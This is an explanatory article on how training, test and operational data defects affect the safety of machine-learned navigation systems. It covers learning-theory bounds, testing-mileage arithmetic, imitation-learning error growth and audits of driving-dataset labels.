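# Data quality and safety in machine-learning navigation systems

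## How navigation systems depend on data, and how data can fail them

A machine-learning navigation system guides a car, aircraft, ship, train or robot with components whose behaviour is learned from recorded examples, called training data. To build a component that recognises pedestrians, for example, engineers collect many pictures of pedestrians and fit a model's parameters to them instead of writing explicit rules. In service, the system also depends on operational data, meaning live sensor readings, position fixes, maps and messages. Either kind of data can be wrong, incomplete or out of date, and any of these faults can lead to an accident.

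In a hypothetical example, a car's developers gathered most of their training images by day, so the images contain thousands of pedestrians but very few after dark. One night the car approaches a person in a dark coat who is crossing an unlit road. The camera captures the person, but the detector's confidence stays below its threshold until the car is close. At 40 km/h the car travels about 11 metres every second, so when it detects the person one second late, it starts braking about 11 metres too late and hits them. The sensors worked and the software ran as built, but the system failed because its training data had too few images of pedestrians at night.

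### The stages of a navigation system

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a sequence of modules. Sensing collects raw readings from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), satellite positioning receivers and inertial units, which measure acceleration and rotation. Localisation combines those readings with a stored map to estimate where the vehicle is and which way it points. Perception uses the readings to describe the surroundings, including the class, position and speed of each object and the area free for driving. Prediction forecasts how other road users will move over the next several seconds. Planning produces a path and a speed, and control converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands.

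In the night-time collision, the error began in perception and passed to the later modules. Prediction had no pedestrian to forecast, planning chose a path through a lane that appeared empty, and control followed that path accurately. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) lists such error propagation among the known weaknesses of modular systems.

An end-to-end model merges the stages into a single network that takes in camera images and other inputs and outputs either steering and acceleration or a path. If it outputs a path, a conventional controller usually still carries it out, as *Beyond Planning* (2026) points out. Developers train the whole network together, so an error in the final driving decision leads to adjustments in every layer, back to the raw input. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), many of these systems keep recognisable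 internal stages but count as end-to-end because all the stages are trained together for the driving behaviour.

Merging the stages changes what counts as a label, the answer attached to each training example. A pedestrian detector in a modular system learns from images on which someone has drawn boxes around pedestrians. An end-to-end model commonly starts by imitating human drivers, so the label is whatever the driver did at that moment. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that in unusual situations examples are sparse and human drivers respond inconsistently, so the labels become less reliable where there are fewest of them. If the training data lacks pedestrians at night, merging the stages does not fill that gap. It can also make the gap harder to diagnose, since a fully merged model need not produce a list of detected objects for an engineer to check.

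### Where data enter

Conventional components have written specifications, but a learned component has training examples instead, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains. That specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. A defect in the training data is therefore close to a design error, present in every vehicle that runs the model until the developers retrain it.

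Developers keep test data out of training and use them to estimate how well the finished model performs. They usually set aside another portion, the development or validation set, to compare versions before the model is finished. A defect in the test data does not change the model, but it distorts the developers' estimate of its performance.

Operational data reach the system while it is moving. A defect in these data, such as one caused by mud on a lens, typically affects one vehicle and lasts only until the mud is gone. Gadd and Martini, who equipped a test vehicle for on-road and off-road driving, describe cameras in *Sufficiency of training* as susceptible to poor weather, lidar as more robust to changes in light but vulnerable to extreme weather, and scanning radar as immune to both. Surveyors prepare maps in advance, like training data, but the vehicle reads them while driving, and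 an error in a shared map affects every vehicle that passes the spot. Many systems rely on detailed, high-definition maps to simplify perception, so a map error can deprive other stages of information they depend on.

Whether a dataset is adequate depends on where the system will operate. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions its developers designed it for. The common definition comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) reports that under this definition the conditions include limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. An ODD can be very narrow. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents SMIRK, a demonstration pedestrian emergency braking system whose ODD allows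 a maximum speed of 70 km/h and no surrounding traffic. Its developers chose these nearly ideal conditions so that they could write a complete safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Engineers also define operational design domains (ODDs) for ships, trains and farm robots. In aviation, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes an ODD for the machine-learning component itself, which then guides the selection, collection and preparation of data. For road vehicles, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley on a draft United Nations regulation, lists what manufacturers would have to describe: geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

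A system's operational design domain (ODD) determines which omissions from its data count as gaps. A lack of night-time pedestrians is a serious defect if the ODD includes city streets at night, but not if it covers only motorways by day. Abrecht and colleagues argue that nobody can specify an ODD down to the level of pixels, where the combinations are practically infinite, so a dataset may cover every listed condition and still lack a pedestrian in a dark coat on an unlit road. The vehicle must also recognise when it has left its ODD, and the National Academies observe that it may have to do so with learned components that also make errors.

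### Data that are wrong, missing or no longer true to the world

Defects fall into three families. Road examples are easy to find in the literature. The aircraft and ship examples below are hypothetical.

Some data are wrong, meaning that a reading, label or map entry does not match the thing it describes. Readings can contain random error, called noise, or systematic error caused by miscalibration. If a knock turns a camera by one degree and the software keeps using the old angle, an object 50 metres ahead is displaced by almost 90 centimetres. Annotators can draw a box in the wrong place, name the wrong class or leave a box out, and the National Academies list all three errors as causes of poor perception. A missing box around a pedestrian is a particular problem because ordinary training then treats that part of the image as background. If annotators marked runway edges a few pixels off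 in the images for a vision-based landing aid, the aid would learn a skewed estimate of the aircraft's position. An autonomous vessel might follow an outdated chart that omits a recent wreck.

A dataset has a coverage gap when it contains few or no examples of some condition inside the ODD, even if every record is accurate. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a dataset without night-time scenes for a system that will drive at night, and another with too few images of obstacles at close range. Similarly, a delivery drone's landing-site detector might have no snow-covered fields in its training data, and a ship's detector might have thousands of container vessels but hardly any kayaks. Such gaps seldom result from carelessness alone, because some conditions are rare and, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance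 of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), some are too expensive or too dangerous to record. Developers can fill part of a gap with simulated scenes, but this introduces a mismatch between the simulation and real conditions.

The third family is distribution shift, in which the conditions in use differ from those that produced the training data. Abrecht and colleagues cite the arrival of electric scooters. Many detection datasets contain none, so a detector would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian, and a prediction module that assumes walking pace would then forecast the wrong position. An airport might replace its approach lights with lamps of another colour and brightness. A wind farm might be built in what was open water when a vessel's developers recorded their radar data. Inputs can also shift when the surroundings stay the same, because sensors age and a manufacturer may fit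 a different camera. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) argues that even a perfect model would face this problem, because the inputs change over time, for example when new vehicles look different from old ones.

These families overlap, and authors divide them differently. The National Academies count poor coverage as one cause of distribution shift, because a vehicle entering a poorly covered part of its ODD meets conditions unlike its training data. Separating the two is still useful because the remedies differ. Developers can look for coverage gaps before release by comparing the data with the ODD, whereas later changes in the world require monitoring and fresh data after release. A stale map also results from a change in the world, but it belongs with wrong data because it is incorrect about a particular place. An old street photograph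 without scooters is still a correct record of that street on that day, but it represents present conditions less well.

### From defect to harm

A defect in the data can lead to an injury only through several steps. Abrecht and colleagues describe these steps in terms aligned with ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard that covers unsafe behaviour in systems without faults. A problem in the data leaves a weakness in the model, which has no effect until some condition, such as an unlit road, triggers it. The model then gives a wrong output, which may or may not produce hazardous behaviour. For example, if a model mistakes a new kind of stop sign for another sign that also orders a stop, the car still stops despite the wrong output.

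The danger of failing to detect a vehicle also depends on its distance, since a miss may cause a crash if the vehicle is close but may be harmless if it is far away. A hazardous manoeuvre, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, ends in a collision only if the other driver cannot stop in time.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculate in *The missing link* how much error one design can absorb. Their car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, and its lidar detector processes ten frames a second. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a. From 40 km/h, this car needs about 31 metres at its comfortable braking rate of 2.01 m/s² and about 22 metres at its maximum of 2.86 m/s². It begins comfortable braking early enough to stop 4 metres short of the vehicle, which leaves some room to brake harder later if something interrupts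 the manoeuvre. In the worst case, the interruption starts just under 20 metres from the stopped vehicle. If the car accelerates there for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, full braking afterwards cannot prevent a crash.

However, a missed detection does not interrupt the braking at once. The detector feeds a tracker, which stores each object's recent positions and drops an object only after nine consecutive misses. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses (nine to lose the track and five more to use up the remaining room), so the detector can fail for most of a second without any consequence.

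The pattern of misses matters as well as their number. In this example, two separate runs of nine misses do no harm, although they add up to 18. The pattern depends partly on the type of data defect. Errors due to rain or snow may be independent from one moment to the next, and a tracker can bridge scattered errors. But Salay and colleagues warn that a detector that misses an unusual-looking car once is likely to keep missing it. A coverage gap tends to cause repeated misses of this kind. The person in the dark coat is as unlike the training data in the fourteenth frame as in the first, so the tracker gives little protection.

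A second sensor can also compensate for an error if the design allows it. In SMIRK, the radar first detects an imminent collision with an object, a neural network then judges whether the object is a pedestrian, and the system brakes only if the network is sufficiently confident. The radar could detect a person at night in time, but the car would still not brake if the network was not confident enough. SMIRK requires this confidence because needless emergency braking is itself dangerous. To limit false alarms further, it rejects input that differs too much from its training data, so it seems that it could also reject a real pedestrian of a kind absent from that data.

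### How faulty test data hide a fault

None of these safeguards helps against defective test data, because such data distort a decision made before the vehicle is on the road. If the developers of the hypothetical car had tested it on enough night-time scenes, they would have found the weakness and could have collected more images or restricted the car to daylight. But the training and test data may well have come from the same vehicles driving at the same hours. Both sets would then lack night-time scenes, and the model would score well on a test that omits the condition it handles worst.

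As a hypothetical example, suppose that 2% of the pedestrians a car meets appear at night, and that its detector misses half of these and 1% of all others. The detector's overall miss rate is about 2%, but a daytime test would put it at 1%. A test set with the right share of night scenes would give the correct 2%, which sounds tolerable, but testers would not see that the detector misses half of the pedestrians at night unless they scored night scenes separately.

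Data leakage, an overlap between training and test data, also makes a model look better than it is. Abbaspour and colleagues describe two common forms: developers put neighbouring frames of one video into both sets, or they draw both sets from the same streets in the same weather. The test then partly measures how well the model reproduces familiar scenes. For this reason, standards include independence between the sets among the safety properties of a dataset. Wrong labels in a test set, by contrast, can make a model look either better or worse than it is. The National Academies recommend that a separate team write its own data requirements for verification and collect its own data, which makes it less likely that one team's oversights affect both sets.

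### The kinds of evidence

Researchers study different parts of this chain with different methods. Theory can establish what must follow from stated assumptions, such as how far a shift in conditions can raise a model's error. Dataset audits count the bad labels and gaps in data that developers actually use. Interviews with the people who specify and label the data can explain how those defects arise and why they go uncorrected. Controlled experiments isolate a cause best, because the experimenter can damage or withhold one part of the data and hold the rest fixed. Closed-loop tests, in which the system's actions change what it meets next, show whether the vehicle still drives safely after a detection error. Trials of runtime monitors measure whether a system can recognise unreliable input early enough to act. Crash reports, recalls and official investigations establish that a failure occurred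 in real traffic, although tracing it back to particular training images would require records that usually only the manufacturer holds.

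## What theory says about missing, wrong and shifted data

Most learning theory assumes that every example comes independently from one unchanging distribution, and that the model later receives inputs from the same distribution. When this holds, a model's score on a large test set is close to its score in service. Missing, wrong and shifted data all break this assumption, and several results describe how much harm this can do. Some are simple enough to work out on paper, while others are limits that engineers can rarely calculate for a real vehicle but that show what the danger depends on.

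### How far a shift can raise the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how badly a model can perform in a new setting, given its performance in the old one. They call the old setting the source and the new one the target. Their result concerns classifiers that give yes-or-no answers, for example whether a patch of an image contains a pedestrian. For any such classifier h,

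ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

Here ε_T(h) is the classifier's error rate in the target and ε_S(h) is its error rate in the source, which developers can estimate from ordinary test data.

The distance d measures how different the source and target are for the kind of model in use. Two classifiers that the training method could have produced may disagree at different rates in the source and the target. The largest difference between these rates, over all such pairs of classifiers, is ½d. Estimating d requires no labels, because it depends only on whether two classifiers give the same answer.

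The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier of that kind could reach. It is large when the same input has different correct answers in the two settings. Suppose one city allows a right turn at a red light and another forbids it. Even if their junctions look identical, so that the distance is zero, no single rule is correct in both cities.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that reaches λ. In the target, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong. The two disagree in the target at most ½d more often than in the source, and in the source they disagree only where at least one is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

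Suppose a pedestrian classifier is wrong on 1% of daytime images and its developers want to use it at night. Suppose the pair of classifiers whose disagreement rate changes most between day and night disagrees on 3% of day images and 25% of night images, and that λ is 4%. The night error is then at most 1 + 22 + 4 = 27%, but it could be much lower, such as 2%.

In practice, the developers could not estimate λ without labelled data from the target, according to *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020). If they had enough labelled night images, they could measure the night error directly. The distance is also hard to estimate, according to *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021), because it requires a search for the worst case over a family of models. Ben-David and colleagues approximate a closely related distance by training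 a classifier to distinguish source examples from target examples. But almost any image model can distinguish day from night, so the estimated distance would be close to its maximum, and the bound would allow an error of 100% even for a detector that works well at night.

A further term covers the error in estimating the distance from a finite sample. It grows with the flexibility of the model family, which theorists measure by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of one million and a million unlabelled images from each setting, this term is more than 21, whereas an error rate cannot exceed 1. Modern networks have millions of adjustable parameters, so the formula gives no usable safety figure for them. A missed pedestrian ten metres ahead also counts the same in the formula as one on the far pavement.

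The bound can also represent wrong labels if we treat the annotators' answers as the source and the truth as the target. Suppose annotators consistently leave out people pushing prams, who make up 1% of cases. A model that reproduces the labels perfectly has zero source error but is still wrong 1% of the time, and more data with the same mistake would not help.

Labelled examples from the new setting help. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training that gives a weight α to target examples and 1 − α to source examples. The weighted error can then differ from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ), so the distance d between the settings matters less as α rises. But a small target sample gives a noisy estimate, so the best α depends on how much data each setting supplies. Experiments are needed to find how much accuracy a given detector loses at night or in a new city.

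### Conditions that the data never captured

The probability of a coverage gap is simpler to calculate. Suppose a condition, such as snow on a runway, occurs in a fraction p of the situations inside the ODD, and developers record n situations independently. Each recording misses the condition with probability 1 − p, so all n miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) for small p.

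If a condition occurs once in 10,000 situations, 10,000 recordings leave a 37% chance that the data contain no example of it. It takes about 30,000 recordings to reduce that chance to 5%. A system may also have to cope with many such conditions. If there were a thousand, each this rare, 30,000 recordings would still leave out about 50 of them.

The formula applies only to independent recordings, and frames from the same drive are not independent. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 frames from 500 drives, in a place where it snows on one drive in a thousand. Snow usually lasts for a whole drive, so the relevant n is 500, and the chance that the dataset contains no snow is about 61%. Using n = 100,000 would make snow seem almost certain to appear.

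Developers can use p only for conditions they have thought of. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking, also covers conditions they haven't thought of. It puts the total probability of all unseen kinds of thing at roughly N₁/n, where N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n observations. If a ship's cameras record 10,000 independent encounters and 50 kinds of object appear exactly once, about 0.5% of future encounters will involve a kind absent from the data.

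This works because a kind with probability p appears exactly once in n observations with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, the probability that the kind is absent from the first n − 1 observations and appears in the nth. Summing over all kinds gives the probability that the nth observation is of a new kind. The estimate depends on how finely objects are divided into kinds, and it doesn't identify the missing kinds or show whether they are dangerous.

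Developers usually improve an autonomous vehicle by driving it, waiting for a failure and fixing the cause. Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of these vehicles, argues in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that this method could fail because there are so many kinds of rare event. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* similarly argues that each rare event is unlikely, and so probably absent from the training data, but that there are so many of them that their combined risk is too large to ignore.

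The benefit of fixing dangerous surprises depends on how many kinds there are. Suppose two vehicles each meet one such surprise per 100,000 miles. The first faces ten kinds, each occurring once per million miles, and the second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per ten billion miles. Both drive a million miles, meet about ten surprises, and get a perfect fix for every kind they met. The first vehicle has probably met six of its ten kinds, so its rate of surprises falls by almost two thirds. The second has met about ten of its 100,000 kinds, so its rate falls by about 0.01%.

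The Good–Turing estimate can distinguish these cases. If nearly every surprise is the first of its kind, most of the risk comes from situations the data does not contain. Whether real driving resembles the second vehicle has to be measured. Koopman claims only that a heavy tail could make the drive-and-fix method fail. He suggests generalising from recorded events to whole classes of unusual situation, so that one fix covers many kinds of surprise.

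### What an average conceals

An average can hide a weakness in one condition even when the test data include that condition. Suppose 2% of pedestrians appear at night, and a detector misses 20% of them but only 1% of pedestrians overall. Out of 10,000 pedestrians, it misses 40 of the 200 at night and 60 (about 0.6%) of the other 9,800. Its miss rate is more than 30 times higher at night, and night-time pedestrians account for 40% of all misses.

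Choosing between versions by their average miss rate can make this worse. Suppose a new version misses 30% of pedestrians at night but only 0.3% of the others. Its overall miss rate is about 0.9%, which is lower than the old version's, even though it misses 50% more pedestrians at night.

The average miss rate also changes with the mix of conditions in which the detector is used. If an operator moves the original detector to a night delivery service, where 20% of pedestrians appear at night, the overall miss rate rises from 1% to about 4.5%, even though each of the detector's two miss rates stays the same. A team could predict the new figure only if it had recorded the two rates separately.

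In the same way, total casualties can hide harm concentrated in one group. Koopman and Widen argue in a Safety-Critical Systems Club paper that developers of autonomous vehicles must avoid transferring risk onto vulnerable people, even if the net risk is lower than with human driving. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives the example of deaths rising sharply among schoolchildren while total deaths fall, which the public would be unlikely to accept. Someone who cares only about the number of lives saved might accept that trade, but would still want separate figures for each group, because a fix often saves the most lives in a group with an unusually high death rate.

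### How much failure-free driving proves

If developers cannot list every gap, they might hope to show by driving far enough that the remaining gaps do not matter. The formula for an absent condition tells them how far. If a vehicle fails with probability p on each mile, independently, it completes n miles without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the developers need a run so long that a vehicle with rate p would complete it only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

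n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which is close to 3/p when p is small.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applied this to deaths on American roads. Human drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

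This distance is a minimum because it allows no deaths during the test. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which Kalra and Paddock calculate would take 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating a real 20% improvement on human drivers, the hundred cars would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

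The test is also hard for a safe vehicle to pass. A car as safe as human drivers would complete 275 million miles without a death only 5% of the time. A car ten times safer would still fail about one time in four. Both a failed test and a short run without deaths are therefore weak evidence of how safe a vehicle is.

Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, points out that Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, had already made this argument in aerospace almost 25 years before 2016. The arithmetic also applies to an autonomous ship or train, with hours or voyages in place of miles.

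Counting events that are more frequent than deaths reduces the number of test miles needed. At the human rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock calculate that 3.9 million failure-free miles would be enough for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. Near misses and hard braking are more frequent still. But these counts support a claim about deaths only if their ratio to deaths is known. Human drivers have about 170 reported crashes for every death, and a learned system's ratio could be different. It might hardly ever bump another car in slow traffic yet fail to brake at high speed for an unusual pedestrian. It could then have fewer crashes than a human driver but more deaths.

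Testers can use simulation to concentrate on situations where failures are likely. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* observes that random testing may consist almost entirely of safe cases, and gives the example of a car following another that brakes abruptly. If testers make abrupt braking a thousand times more common in the simulator than on the road, they can count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash and still estimate the real rate. The method needs a good estimate of how often the event occurs on the road, and a simulator that reproduces what the sensors and other drivers would do. It also leaves out any event that nobody thought to simulate, so it does not deal with Koopman's surprises.

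Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and rules that adapt as evidence accumulates. Such a staged release gathers miles much faster. Ten thousand cars at the pace in their example would cover 275 million miles in about 46 days, but the public would bear the risk while the evidence was being collected.

A more basic objection is that the formula ignores everything known about the vehicle except its mileage. One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* prefers to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence developers already had, since nobody would build a vehicle without many precautions. Suppose the engineering evidence justifies 90% confidence that a car has a tenth of the human death rate, and leaves a 10% chance that it has twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance that it has the higher rate falls to about 1.4%. If the two rates had been equally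 likely at the start, that chance would be about 11% after the same miles. This reasoning makes better use of a practical amount of driving, but its conclusion depends heavily on the starting figure. Developers have to justify that figure with other evidence, including evidence about their data.

Every software update may invalidate the miles driven before it, a problem for both calculations that Koopman (2025) raises in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Ten thousand cars driving nonstop cover only about 42 million miles in a week, so if weekly updates each reset the count, the fleet would never reach 275 million. Most updates probably change little, so discarding all earlier miles seems too strict, but the formula cannot determine how many of them still count.

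### Planners that learn by copying

Behaviour cloning, which trains a planner to copy human drivers, has a further problem because the planner's own actions determine what it sees next. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting errors can grow with the square of the length of the task.

Suppose the model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations that the human driver also met. If a mistake makes the car drift slightly towards the kerb, where the human never drove, the training data contain no example of how to recover, and the next action may be worse. In the worst case the model never recovers, and every remaining step is bad. The first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can lead to up to T bad steps, so the expected number of bad steps can approach T²ε, up to a constant factor. If mistakes did not affect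 later steps, the expected number would be only Tε.

At ten decisions a second, one minute of driving has 600 steps. If ε is one in 10,000, isolated mistakes would add up to 0.06 bad steps a minute, whereas the quadratic limit allows up to 36. The data covered the human's driving completely, but the model created a gap by steering into situations that the human had avoided.

Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several episodes, with control passing gradually from the expert to the learner. DAgger, the best-known later method, lets the learner drive and asks the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached. Under suitable conditions, the number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to T. Using DAgger on a public road would mean letting an unfinished model drive into dangerous situations, so developers usually need a simulator or a closed track.

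Later work narrows the problem for some tasks. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) recounts a 2024 result by Foster and co-authors, who showed that longer tasks need not harm performance at all if the model is trained with log loss, which penalises it for giving low probability to the expert's action. The result applies most naturally when actions come from a short list, such as moves in a game, because the model can then match the expert exactly. If it does so throughout, it only meets situations like those in its training data.

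A steering angle can take any value within a range, so a model will come close to the human's angle but almost never match it. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for some systems with continuous actions, the model's error in use, relative to its error on the expert's data, grows exponentially with the length of the task. This happens even when the system is stable, meaning that small disturbances die away on their own, and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. For example, a 2-millimetre deviation that grows exponentially, by 5% at every step, reaches about 26 centimetres after 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten decisions a second.

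The proof uses two systems that cannot be distinguished from the expert's data alone. A response to a small deviation that stabilises one system destabilises the other, so a learner that imitates the expert closely must fail on at least one of them. The proof shows that bad cases exist but does not show that driving is one of them, and it applies only to learners that are themselves smooth and simple. In simulations of a deliberately difficult system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that plain behaviour cloning accumulated large errors. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by a random process, did better, and committing to four or eight actions at a time improved them further. Both techniques are common in robotics. If the system is unstable, however, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

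Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids the severe growth in error if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough around the ideal path and the expert steadies the system. Recordings of flawless lane-keeping may therefore be worse training data than recordings that include small deviations and recoveries. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for learners that practise as well as copy. If such a learner cannot match the expert, it benefits from practising in a broader set of situations than the expert visits.

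### Copying the wrong cue

Copying can also fail when the model relies on something that accompanies the right action but does not cause it. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a camera that sees both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so the light is already on in most frames with braking. A model can therefore predict the driver's braking well from the light alone, even on held-out recordings, where the light and the brake still go together. When the model drives, nobody presses the brake first, so the light stays off and the car does not stop for a pedestrian. If the dashboard were hidden, the model would have to learn from the road.

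Any record of recent actions can mislead a model in the same way as the light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identifies the previous action as a common false cue for models that receive a history of observations. If a driver's action changes in only one frame out of a hundred, a model that always repeats the last action is right 99% of the time. It is wrong only when the action changes, such as when the driver starts to brake or turn.

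de Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the inputs of several simulated control tasks and video games, with the model design and the demonstrations unchanged. The models with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well or never managed it. In the game Pong, the extra input improved the model's predictions on held-out demonstrations and worsened its play.

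They also reproduce driving results by Wang and co-authors from a realistic video game. A model given the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them, but it travelled little more than half as far. It needed 2.94 interventions on average, compared with 1.30 for the other model, and had 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38. This comparison is weaker evidence of causal confusion than the controlled tasks, because the collision counts varied a great deal and adding a history of positions changes more than one thing.

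Collecting more of the same recordings may not fix the problem, because the false cue predicts braking in all of them. In the terms of *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), the hazard on the road is a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. To separate the braking from the light, someone has to change one without the other, for instance by switching the light on at random and asking the expert what to do. The National Academies suggest that developers who can anticipate a false cue can design the training data to break the correlation, but warn that such controlled interventions may be difficult in safety-critical applications.

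### Where real roads depart from the assumptions

Over a long enough period, the assumption of an unchanging distribution fails on any road, and the National Academies conclude that standard learning theory then breaks down. A clean record of 275 million miles, or a Good–Turing estimate from last year's data, describes only the conditions in which the data were collected. Ben-David's bound allows for change but requires data from the new conditions, which nobody has before the change occurs.

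The formulas for gaps and for testing also assume that the recorded miles are a fair sample of the miles the vehicles will drive in service. Developers choose where and when to drive, and have practical reasons to prefer good weather and familiar streets. Failure-free miles on a sunny motorway provide almost no evidence about safety on city streets in the rain. Other people may also behave differently once the vehicles are common. For example, pedestrians may learn that the cars always give way and start to step out in front of them.

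Errors are not independent, either between cars or between frames of a single encounter. Cars in a fleet run the same model, so a new kind of roadworks that causes an error in one will probably cause it in all of them. Within an encounter, suppose a detector misses night-time pedestrians in 20% of frames on average. If the misses were independent, the run of 14 that leads to a crash in the braking example of Salay and colleagues would have a probability of about one in six billion. If the detector instead recognised 80% of these pedestrians in every frame and the other 20% in none, its average miss rate would be the same, but one pedestrian in five would go undetected for the whole approach.

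## What audits of driving datasets and interviews with their makers have found

To estimate how many labels in a driving dataset are wrong, researchers relabel part of it more carefully and compare the two versions. In well-known datasets, they have found unlabelled pedestrians, misplaced bounding boxes and vehicles left unlabelled in every frame. Reported error rates vary from a few per cent to more than half, mostly because auditors count different objects.

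### How a label audit works

In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues audited the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a road-scene benchmark from 2012. They first searched 1,497 of its 7,481 training images for every visible person. Some annotators drew boxes around people directly, while others placed a point on each person before drawing the box. The team merged the results because each method found people the other had missed.

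Next, 11 people judged whether each box contained a real human, and 11 judged what the person was doing, because KITTI has separate classes for cyclists and seated people. The team multiplied the two fractions to estimate the probability that the box contained a pedestrian. If 10 of 11 people saw a human and 9 of 11 said that the person was standing or walking, the probability was about 0.74. Unclear cases got extra answers, which brought the average to 48 per box. A check of 200 images suggested that the new labels missed about 0.5% of pedestrians.

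To compare original and new boxes, auditors use intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1. Moving one sideways by a third of its width lowers the IoU to 0.5. Penquitt and colleagues counted a pedestrian as missing if the new box overlapped no original box, and as misplaced if it overlapped one with an IoU below 0.5. In an audit with several classes, two matching boxes with different class names count as a classification error.

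These rules affect the results. In a crowd, the new box around an unlabelled pedestrian may slightly overlap the old box around the person next to them, and the audit then records a misplaced box instead of a missing one. Auditors must also decide how small an object must be for them to ignore it, and how many annotators must agree that an object is there.

### How many labels are missing or misplaced

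The KITTI audit found 97 missing and 109 misplaced pedestrian labels, compared with 896 original labels. This count covers pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall with a probability of at least 0.8, and excludes the "don't care" regions, which KITTI's makers marked because they contain unlabelled objects. Penquitt and colleagues divide the 206 errors by the sum of errors and original labels, and report a rate of 18%. When they count every visible pedestrian with a probability of at least 0.5, the errors rise to 862 and the rate to 49%.

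They describe 18% as a minimum, but their counts also support a lower figure. They found 42 missing and 87 misplaced labels among pedestrians at least 40 pixels tall, which gives about 13% by the same formula. This is only approximate, because the 896 original labels include smaller pedestrians.

An object's height in an image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a limit on height is roughly a limit on distance. A pedestrian who is 40 pixels tall at 30 metres is 24 pixels tall at 50 metres. Whether it is safe to ignore distant pedestrians depends on the car's speed. In Salay and colleagues' braking example, the car can stop from 40 km/h in about 22 metres, but it would need about 66 metres to stop from 70 km/h at the same braking rate.

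In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) extended the method to all the main classes in KITTI. They also applied it to Cityscapes, which contains street scenes too, and to COCO and Pascal VOC, which contain everyday photographs. The table gives the errors they found as a percentage of the original labels. The first figure in each pair covers all objects with a probability of at least 0.5, and the second covers only objects at least 40 pixels tall with a probability of at least 0.8.

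| Dataset | Original labels | Missing | Misplaced | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 57.4% / 2.4% | 18.1% / 5.5% | 2.6% / 1.2% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 8.4% / 3.6% | 3.8% / 2.1% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 44.1% / 7.3% | 21.0% / 9.5% | 0.7% / 0.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 11.6% / 2.4% | 7.0% / 4.1% | 0.2% / 0.1% |

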